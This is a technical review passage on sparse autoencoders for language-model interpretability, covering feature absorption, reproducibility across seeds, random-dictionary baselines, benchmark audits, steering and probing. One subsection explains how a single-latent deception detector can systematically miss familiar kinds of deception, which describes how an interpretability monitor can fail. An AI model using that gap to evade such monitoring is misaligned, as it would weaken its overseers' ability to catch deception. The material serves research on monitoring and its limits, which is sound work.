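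On Gemma-2-2B they used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next wider one. This scored better than an ordinary autoencoder and an equally weighted Matryoshka autoencoder on several measures, including how well a few latents predict labelled properties. Removing a misleading association from a classifier worked best when the inner levels had more weight, and they could not explain why. They also show that one constant can't always balance every feature.

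Martin-Linares and Ling summarise results from SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption and splitting than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. Their results held steady or improved as the dictionary became wider, while those of other designs often levelled off or got worse. Matryoshka autoencoders take more computation to train because every level needs its own reconstruction, and some of their latents remain redundant or hard to interpret.

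### Using one latent as a detector

Someone who wants to use a single latent to detect a property, such as deception in a model's output, would usually check it by reading the passages on which it is most active. This tests the latent's precision, so a latent that misses many cases can still pass. Suppose ten breeds account for half of all mentions of dogs, and each has a latent that has absorbed "dog". The dog latent can then be right every time it is active and still miss half of the mentions.

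The missed cases are the ones common or distinctive enough to have their own latents, so a detector might miss one familiar kind of deception every time. Checking more tokens of the same passage doesn't help a dog detector if the whole passage is about a golden retriever, which has its own latent. Lowering the detection threshold helps when absorption is partial, but not when the general latent doesn't activate at all.

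Finding the gaps requires labelled examples of many specific kinds. Researchers could also train a probe on those examples, and in the first-letter experiments probes did better than the latents of every dictionary.

Another option is to add the absorbing latents to the detector, but they are hard to find. Chanin and colleagues report that most have a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the probe has a standard deviation of about 0.02 around zero, so about 130 of 16,384 unrelated latents would exceed 0.05 by chance. Testing how each candidate affects the model's answers can identify the absorbing ones, but this requires a prompt whose answer depends on the property, which is much easier to write for spelling than for deception.

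We can conclude little from a latent's failure to fire until someone has measured its recall. If 1% of passages are deceptive and the latent fires on half of those and no others, a passage on which it doesn't fire still has about a 0.5% chance of being deceptive. With 95% recall, the chance would be about 0.05%.

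## Whether the same features return with another seed or size

Since latents change as a dictionary widens, it is unclear which dictionary, if any, lists the network's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls the entries of such a list *canonical units*. It requires the list to be unique, so that independent attempts produce the same entries, and complete, so that it includes everything the layer represents. The entries must also be atomic, meaning that none of them is a combination of simpler ones.

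### Moving latents between dictionaries

A wider dictionary usually reconstructs activations better, either because it has latents for features that a narrower one lacks or because it represents the same features in finer detail. To tell these apart, Leask and colleagues developed *stitching*. They added the contribution of a latent from a wide dictionary to a narrow dictionary's reconstruction and checked whether the error fell.

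Suppose the narrow dictionary has only a "dog" latent with direction $a$, and the input is a golden retriever, $a + b$. The reconstruction is $a$ and the squared error is 1. Adding a latent for $b$ reduces the error to 0 because $b$ was missing from the reconstruction. Adding a second "dog" latent instead gives $2a$ and raises the error to 2, because the reconstruction now includes $a$ twice.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, by adding latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the wider dictionary's latents were sorted by their highest cosine similarity to any direction in the narrower one. Latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error when added, and more similar ones tended to increase it. Of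 the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the narrowest. One of these responds to "make sure". On tokens where it is active, the narrowest dictionary's error was 22% higher than on other tokens, compared with 13% higher for the dictionary that has the latent. Adding all the unmatched latents reduced the narrowest dictionary's error by almost 10%.

The other latents mostly represented information the narrow dictionary already captured. When Leask's group used them to replace the corresponding narrow latents, instead of adding them, fewer latents were usually active on each token.

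The narrow dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and there is no evidence that the widest one was complete. Doubling the width from 49,152 to 98,304 still reduced the error by about 6%.

### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the wide dictionaries each resembled several latents in the narrow ones. A sparsity penalty would produce such latents even if the network represented their parts separately, because they reduce the number of active latents. For example, one latent for blue squares replaces two, "blue" and "square".

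To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained *meta-autoencoders*, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder. From the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, they learned 2,304 *meta-latents*, with about four used for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into six meta-latents: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

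The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%, so the latents do share parts. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These would describe Apple's iOS just as well, so whatever distinguishes Android must be in the 45% that the meta-latents missed. The network could have a direction for Android alone, which the latent mixes with more general ones, as a retriever latent does when it absorbs "dog". The experiment is good evidence that latents are not atomic, but it doesn't settle whether the network's own features are atomic.

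### Runs that differ only in their seed

A random seed sets an autoencoder's initial weights. If a dictionary listed canonical units, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents. Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, and Leask's group, using autoencoders with an L1 penalty, found that 94% of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same width.

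Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement with TopK autoencoders. They trained two with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

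In Pythia-160M, widening the dictionary or allowing more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. In GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK ones. Latents that fired often were more likely to recur.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder would not have known to look for the citation latent.

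In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

| | Leask and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
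|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Sparsity method | L1 penalty | TopK | TopK | TopK |
| Width | several | 32,768 | 131,072 | 16,384 |
| Directions compared | decoder | encoder and decoder | encoder and decoder | decoder |
| Average share matched in another run | 94% | 42% | 30% | about 75% |

### What counts as a match

These percentages depend more on the matching threshold than on whether matches must be one-to-one. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same result when they took each latent's nearest neighbour instead, as did Gerasimov's group.

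A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two perpendicular directions can both match a third one halfway between them. For example, one dictionary might have separate directions $a$ for "dog" and $b$ for "golden retriever", while in another the retriever latent has absorbed "dog" and points along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The two retriever latents then have a decoder similarity of 0.707, and the two dog latents have an encoder similarity of 0.707. The other two similarities are 1. Every latent therefore has a match even under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, although the dog latent in the second dictionary does not activate on any retriever.

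The same threshold can hide arbitrary choices. Suppose one run spaces eight latents evenly around a circular feature, and another run places its eight halfway between them. Every latent then has a partner in the other run with a similarity of 0.92, so all eight count as shared even though the two runs have no direction in common.

Comparing activations instead of directions can expose some of these differences, but no threshold is obviously right. Leask's group used thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 because adding a latent stopped helping at roughly those values. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised their threshold, fewer latents counted as stable in every design, but the ranking of the designs did not change.

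An average similarity can be even harder to interpret. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) matched TopK dictionaries from different seeds in experiments on image models and found an average similarity of about 0.5. They suggest as a first approximation that half the concepts recur and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every latent matched its partner with a similarity of exactly 0.5, and then none would pass a threshold of 0.7.

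### Why runs disagree

Poor optimisation is one possible reason that runs disagree. The loss has many local minima, and runs that start in different places may get stuck in different ones. Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov's group increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, though a run can stay in a poor local minimum however long it trains. If poor optimisation is the cause, runs with lower losses should agree more with one another.

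Dictionaries may also differ between seeds because many are equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so sparse codes that use several of them are not unique. Autoencoders trained on this data recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the other twenty had only about a 25% chance of recurring with another seed.

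They argue that something similar happens in GPT-2, where unstable latents from different runs occupy similar subspaces. But the effective rank of those subspaces, a measure of how many dimensions the directions really use, was about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and subspaces that large overlap a good deal by chance. Better evidence comes from a classifier they trained to pick out one run's unstable latents by their directions. It did almost as well on other runs, with an F1 score of about 0.7, so the instability is concentrated in particular regions of the space.

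The disagreement could also arise because the layer has more features than the dictionary has latents, and each run finds a different selection. For this explanation to fit the data, some features would have to be found almost every time and others very rarely. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in any other run, only about 1% of latents ($0.58^8$) would be absent from eight other runs. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of latents were absent from the other eight.

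That is plausible if frequent features nearly always get a latent and rare ones get the remaining latents in only some runs. But there would have to be at least 32,000 rare features, because about 1,600 of the 16,384 latents in each GPT-2 run recurred in at most 5% of the other runs.

Stitching latents between runs of the same width could help decide between these explanations. If a latent that appears in only one run reduces the other's error when added to it, the latent carries information that the other run lacks, as the selection account predicts. If it increases the error, the other run probably represents the same information with different directions. Poor optimisation would be more likely if swapping in a whole group of latents from another run lowered the error without raising L0, and those latents remained after further training.

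The descriptions of GPT-2's unstable latents fit more than one explanation for their instability. A latent for words that start with "Tor" could be a rare feature that most runs miss. One that responds to words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of" looks more like an arbitrary grouping. The unstable latents contributed little to the model's predictions. Removing a random set of stable latents harmed predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, although the unstable ones fired a little less than half as often.

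The latents that do recur reflect something GPT-2 learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

### Making dictionaries agree

An L1 penalty makes dictionaries more reproducible but less accurate at reconstructing activations. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison at an L0 of about 60, 81% of latents were stable and explained variance was 0.83 with the penalty, compared with 52% and 0.89 with TopK. However, JumpReLU matched a TopK autoencoder's explained variance of 0.90 with a third as many unstable latents, using 93 active latents instead of 80.

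Fel and colleagues instead restrict where the directions can point. In an *archetypal* autoencoder, each dictionary direction is a weighted average of real activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$v_j = w_{j1}x_1 + \dots + w_{jn}x_n, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad w_{j1} + \dots + w_{jn} = 1.$$

One method requires every dictionary direction to lie in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region containing all the activation vectors. A relaxed version allows small departures from the hull. Fel's group reports that, on image models, the relaxed version is much more stable than ordinary autoencoders and reconstructs about as well.

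The constraint can exclude the correct direction for a feature. If the data contain only dogs ($a$) and golden retrievers ($a + b$), every weighted average has the form $a + sb$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, so none points along $b$, the direction that distinguishes retrievers from other dogs. More generally, if feature strengths are non-negative and feature directions are perpendicular, averaging inputs never removes a feature. An average can then isolate one feature only if some input contains that feature alone, which is unlikely in a language model with dozens of active features per token. This may help explain why Gerasimov's group could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal autoencoders on text.

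A dictionary can also easily be stable without finding any features. One that copies its input along the original axes is the same every time it is trained. Restricting the directions a dictionary can use makes agreement between dictionaries less informative, because some of the agreement comes from the restriction.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this by combining ordinary runs. They pooled the latents from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, and its latents were slightly easier to describe (an average score of 0.85 instead of 0.82). It was slightly worse at removing a chosen concept without disturbing others. The method requires several training runs instead of one. During the final training, some latents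 drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that such directions help reconstruction.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that canonical units may exist despite these results. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ *atomic* features, with non-negative strengths and directions suitable for compressed sensing. They prove that if every combination of $K$ atomic features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary describes all the vectors exactly with fewer active entries. A dictionary with fewer directions would need at least twice as many active entries on some input. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared only dictionaries of the same width and sparsity.

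Real dictionaries are too narrow and reconstruct imperfectly, so the more relevant result is what they call the *recovery principle*. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the $m$ most common. A dictionary of width $m$ whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

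for some constant $C$. It also needs the right sparsity, and each atom must sometimes occur without each of the others. For example, an entry for "tree beside a sidewalk" saves little if some trees stand alone, since describing those would take another entry for "no sidewalk". A separate theorem covers hierarchies, where the second condition fails.

The guarantee covers few atoms. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$ and $C$ is 1, a dictionary with 16,384 latents is guaranteed to recover about 128 atoms. If frequency falls only as $1/i$, roughly as word frequencies do, and there are ten times as many atoms as latents, the guarantee covers none. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

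They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match above 0.7 in every wider one. For one of the models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, 73% matched by direction but 60% by activation, so some latents kept their direction while firing on different texts. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. PCA is a weak baseline because components with similar variances can rotate freely when the data change.

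The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return in a much wider dictionary. This happened with a latent for words starting with "a", which became less complete as the dictionary widened and then recovered. But Peng and colleagues had also raised the number of active latents, from 32 in the narrow dictionaries to 128 in the two widest. When they gave the narrow dictionaries as many active latents as the widest, the dip disappeared. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the earlier finding, that too low an L0 causes splitting, than for a separate effect of width.

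However, raising L0, which allows more active latents, reduced agreement between seeds on both Pythia-160M and GPT-2. Perhaps a low L0 makes different runs learn the same wrong mixtures of features, in which case agreement would be a poor guide to the right L0.

Peng and colleagues also reverse Leask's account, in which latents in a wide dictionary are combinations of latents from a narrower one. They describe the narrow dictionary's latents as "molecules" made of the wide dictionary's latents. One latent in their dictionary of 4,096 mixes the Transformers films, electrical transformers and mathematical transforms, which have separate latents in the dictionary of 131,072. Peng and colleagues assume part of what they want to show by treating the widest dictionary's latents as atoms, but their account makes a testable prediction. If a dictionary is wide enough and has enough active latents,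 related latents should stop sharing components, and a meta-autoencoder should find little. For latents that detect the first letters of words, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, although L0 had also doubled.

Peng and colleagues propose that different models may even share the same atoms. They compared the widest dictionaries for their two embedding models and found about 11,000 matching latents (8% of each dictionary) at an activation correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. Some matches are on very specific topics, such as milkvetch plants, and would be hard to explain by chance. But most latents have no close counterpart in the other model, so if the atoms are universal, most of them are still missing from at least one of the two dictionaries.

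## What would make a dictionary's features real, and what the tests show

Two dictionaries could share a latent simply because the training text contains an obvious pattern, so their agreement does not show that the network uses it. People who call a latent real may mean that a person can describe what it responds to, or that one can read that property from the activation vector. They may also mean that the latent reflects something the network learned, that changing it changes behaviour as its description predicts, or that the network computes with it. These claims need different tests, and a latent can pass some and fail others.

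### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels.

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Representation | Knowing the activation vector helps to predict the feature's value |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers the value to within a stated error |
| Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and length |
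| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it |

Each claim in the table can hold while the next one fails, and a lower claim does not always imply the ones above it. For example, two rare features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Both are represented, but a linear probe recovers only half the variance of each, so they are not accessible to a linear decoder.

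In the earlier layer with two neurons, Korean text had the direction (0.8, 0.6) and HTTP requests had the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A dictionary that copies the two neurons makes both features accessible, since a weighted sum of its latents gives the strength of either one, but it contains neither feature's direction. A dictionary whose only direction is (0.8, 0.6) identifies Korean correctly, but it reconstructs an HTTP request as zero, so it fails as a substitute for the activation vector.

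The copying dictionary is a perfect substitute, but interventions on it can have unintended effects. Suppose a researcher sees that the latent for the second neuron is active on Korean text, labels it "Korean" and sets it to zero. The vector for Korean text changes from (4, 3) to (4, 0), and the readout for Korean falls from 5 to 3.2. But the vector for an HTTP request also changes, from (−3, 4) to (−3, 0), and the readout for HTTP falls even more, from 5 to 1.8.

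The weekday circle shows that causal deployment can hold without mechanistic faithfulness. Engels and colleagues changed the model's calendar arithmetic by intervening on the circle, but Gupta and colleagues found steps at an early layer that do not fit the account of the circle as a continuous clock.

Two everyday meanings of "real" are not on this scale. One is that a person can describe the latent, which depends partly on the person, who may lack the right concept. The other is that the latent reflects training, which involves comparing a trained network with an untrained one.

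### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

If descriptions fit latents because the network has learned concepts, they should fit much worse when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they also randomised the token embeddings, and in another they kept the trained ones. A third version used the models' weights from before training.

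The control experiment kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no latent could respond consistently to a token such as "dog."

They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of every version, with an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active latents. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models the trained version did better, which fits the clear gap Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer transformer. For the 160-million-parameter model, the conclusion held at expansion factors from 16 to 128.

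A random network can produce describable latents because it passes on structure in its input. If an activation vector is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The code $z$ is the same and only the directions have changed. If each word has its own vector at the input, an autoencoder trained on activations several layers later can still learn a latent for that word, and "responds to the word dog" will describe that latent well. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that random layers can make data look sparser than it was. They left open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

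The trained and random networks did differ in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap's group measured using entropy. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, so the latents in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Training therefore affected the latents in a way that the average description score missed. High entropy alone does not show that a latent stands for an abstract concept, though, because the control's latents also had high entropy and responded to nothing consistent.

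How well a random network does also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study by Karvonen and co-workers, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. A knight fork depends on where several pieces stand, so a latent for one move in the game record would not capture it. This may be why random and trained networks are harder to tell apart on text than on chess.

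### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised the dictionary. Besides their experiment on artificial data, they trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B under three restrictions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and fixed, and the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
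- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weight vectors are random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They had noticed that an ordinary autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved, so they suspected that good scores do not require learning new directions.

The comparison used three scores besides explained variance. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model, given a description of a latent, can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't. Sparse probing classifies texts, for example by language or sentiment, using only the single most useful latent or the top five. The causal editing test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places the city in Japan but still answers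 that its people speak French.

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The paper does not state which baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, but it gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. The table shows the other scores for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160.

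| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained dictionary on everything. The editing scores are also hard to compare directly, because each one averages how well an edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, the average of 0 for change and 1 for preservation. One frozen dictionary for Llama 3 8B confirms this, with an explained variance of zero and an editing score of 0.485. The trained dictionary in the table scores 0.22 above 0.5, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. In Llama 3 8B and in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, even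 fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could match them there with edits that barely work.

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents activate, which the encoder determines. The encoder was still trained in both versions with a restricted decoder. When Korznikov's group froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

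The soft-frozen directions could learn a good deal too. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point $r$ has the form

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random $r$ is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so $u$ can point almost exactly at the feature and $v$ can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen latent being able to reach the exact direction of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. That is correct, but a latent doesn't need the exact direction to have an effect. In the first-letter experiments, the model relied on a component of the "short" latent that had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S.

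Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of about 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. This could mean that the directions hardly matter or that a small learned part is enough. A fully frozen decoder has no learned part and scored 0.55, which favours the second explanation.

The frozen decoder scores well at probing for a different reason, its width. With 73,728 latents, a dictionary is likely to have one that tracks almost any concept by chance. If the activation vectors varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given concept's direction. But if most of the variation were in 50 dimensions, and the random directions were concentrated there too, the best match would be about 0.55. The frozen decoder in the table does use random directions that follow the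 spread of real activation vectors.

With three seeds for each version, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the dictionaries are equally good, because three seeds are enough to detect only fairly large differences. TopK autoencoders, which had recovered the artificial features well, showed the same general pattern as the other designs on Gemma-2-2B.

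These experiments are strong evidence against treating the scores as proof that a dictionary's features are real. If a dictionary with random directions can reach 0.69 on a test, another dictionary's score of 0.72 is little evidence that it has found the model's features. But the experiments don't show that the trained latents are arbitrary, because a dictionary that had found the model's features could also score 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

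### How reliable the benchmarks are

The editing and probing tests come from SAEBench, the most widely used benchmark of its kind, which also scores descriptions. Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

He scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. From that noise, he calculated that a difference between two single runs can be trusted only if it is at least 0.016 for the interpretability score or 0.035 for probing with one latent. If the noise is similar for the dictionaries that Korznikov's group trained, a single run could not reliably detect the probing gap of 0.03 between their frozen decoder and their fully trained dictionary.

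Two measures had worse problems than noise. *Targeted probe perturbation* trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether that classifier's accuracy falls more than the others'. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set where all the doctors are men, and checks whether removing the latents for gender reduces the bias. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse.

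Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset whose true features are known. At the standard setting of 10 removed latents, a perfect dictionary, with 4,096 true directions and exact activations, scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 removed, dictionaries that matched the true features better tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). He recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

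Sparse probing was more reliable. Its scores generally rose as a dictionary's directions matched the true features more closely, and a version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable measure tested. This is compatible with the frozen decoder's success, because a test can rank trained dictionaries in roughly the right order and still give a random one a high score. Probing also stops distinguishing between good dictionaries. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained autoencoders detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average cosine similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

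Most of the measures cannot detect small improvements. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish the versions with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, the best version was different for each seed. Someone who compares similar dictionaries after one run of each may therefore prefer one because of its seed, not its design.

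The audit could not check the interpretability and editing scores against true features, because those scores require real text and a real language model. These scores most directly concern meaning and behaviour, and there is still no such check for them.

### Steering a model with its latents

Interventions can provide evidence that descriptions cannot. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they held the latent for code errors at a high value, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they held it at a negative value, the model predicted the output of faulty code as if the code were correct. They had described both latents from the inputs that activated them, and the effects on the output matched those descriptions.

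This is good evidence that some latents influence behaviour as expected. It is weaker evidence of how Claude normally uses them, since an activation ten times the usual maximum never occurs in ordinary use. It also does not show that latents are a good way to control a model, because asking Claude to pretend to be a bridge might have worked just as well.

In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), steering with latents did worse than prompting, and worse than adding the difference between the average activation vectors of texts with and without the concept. Unlike an autoencoder, this last method needs labelled examples to find its directions. *AxBench* also notes that earlier studies had found mixed results, with a trade-off between controlling a model and preserving its other abilities. Several other steering methods have the same trade-off.

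In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* replied that much of the failure came from the labels, which matter because steering towards a concept requires first finding its latent. When the paper labelled latents with a different method from the one used for Neuronpedia's labels, steering performed about as well as the LoRA baseline from *AxBench*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of weights added to the model. Both sparser and denser autoencoders showed promise for steering.

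The poor results also reflected how people had chosen directions from the dictionaries, so they did not show that the dictionaries lacked useful ones. But matching LoRA does not show that steering with latents beats prompting. Even a clear win over prompting would not settle whether the latents are the model's own features, because a direction can control the model effectively without being something the model normally uses. Conversely, a latent could represent a real feature and still steer badly, for example if the model uses that feature only to determine which earlier words to attend to.

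### Detecting concepts that already have names

If latents stand for concepts the model uses, a classifier built on them should need few training examples, because it would only have to find the right latent rather than fit 2,304 weights to an activation vector. It should also tolerate mislabelled examples and work on new kinds of text.

Kantamneni and co-workers tested these expectations in 2025. According to Chanin's summary, classifiers built on latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activation vectors when data were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. A good dictionary should have had an advantage in these conditions, so the result is stronger evidence against the dictionaries than worse performance on plentiful, clean data would have been.

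Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion that year when it tested the detection of harmful intent in users' prompts, a task closer to practical safety. Linear probes on the raw activation vectors outperformed classifiers built on latents. The team announced in its report's title that it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

Latents could still correspond to real features despite these results, for two reasons. First, a probe uses the whole activation vector, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Second, a probe learns the exact boundary of the category people have labelled, which the model's own features may not match. "Harmful intent" could be a mixture of twenty features, each with its own latent, in which case no single latent would detect it well. These explanations may be right, but they imply that finding the right latent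 is not an easy way to detect the concepts people most want to detect.

### What a latent's weights predict

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from a latent's weights instead of the text that activates it. They compare the latent's decoder direction with the directions the model uses to score possible next tokens, to see which tokens the latent makes more likely. They also compare its encoder weights with the vectors for input tokens, to see which tokens tend to activate it.

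They count a latent as *semantic* if its ten best-matching tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. For example, the best matches for one latent in Gemma 2 9B are "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words. By this definition, about a quarter of the latents for the two Gemma 2 models they tested were semantic on the output side. They set the thresholds at the median values for one chosen layer, so the figure of a quarter depends on that choice, but the pattern across layers was much less sensitive to it.

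In the Gemma 2 models, semantic latents were most common in the first and last layers. Llama 3.1 8B uses different vectors for input and output tokens. Its latents in early layers matched input tokens, while more than half of those in the last layer matched output tokens.

Liu and Deng then removed 100 semantic latents per layer, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's score for the token that each latent should promote. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position and affected the activation vector by a similar amount. Removing the semantic latent changed the score more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

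The predictions came from the weights and were tested by running the model, which is a small step towards mechanistic faithfulness. The step is small partly because whatever a latent writes into the residual stream can reach the output directly. Removing a direction that matches the output direction for "ice" would therefore usually lower the score for "ice", whether or not later layers used it. The test also used the passage on which each latent was most active, where its effect should be largest.

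The other latents may matter in ways that a list of tokens cannot show. Liu and Deng also calculate how a latent's direction would affect the next attention layer, either by changing which positions a given position attends to or by making later positions attend to it more. These effects were strongest in the middle layers. A latent that mainly directs attention could be important to the model's computation and still have no sensible description, so a poor interpretability score does not show that a latent is useless.

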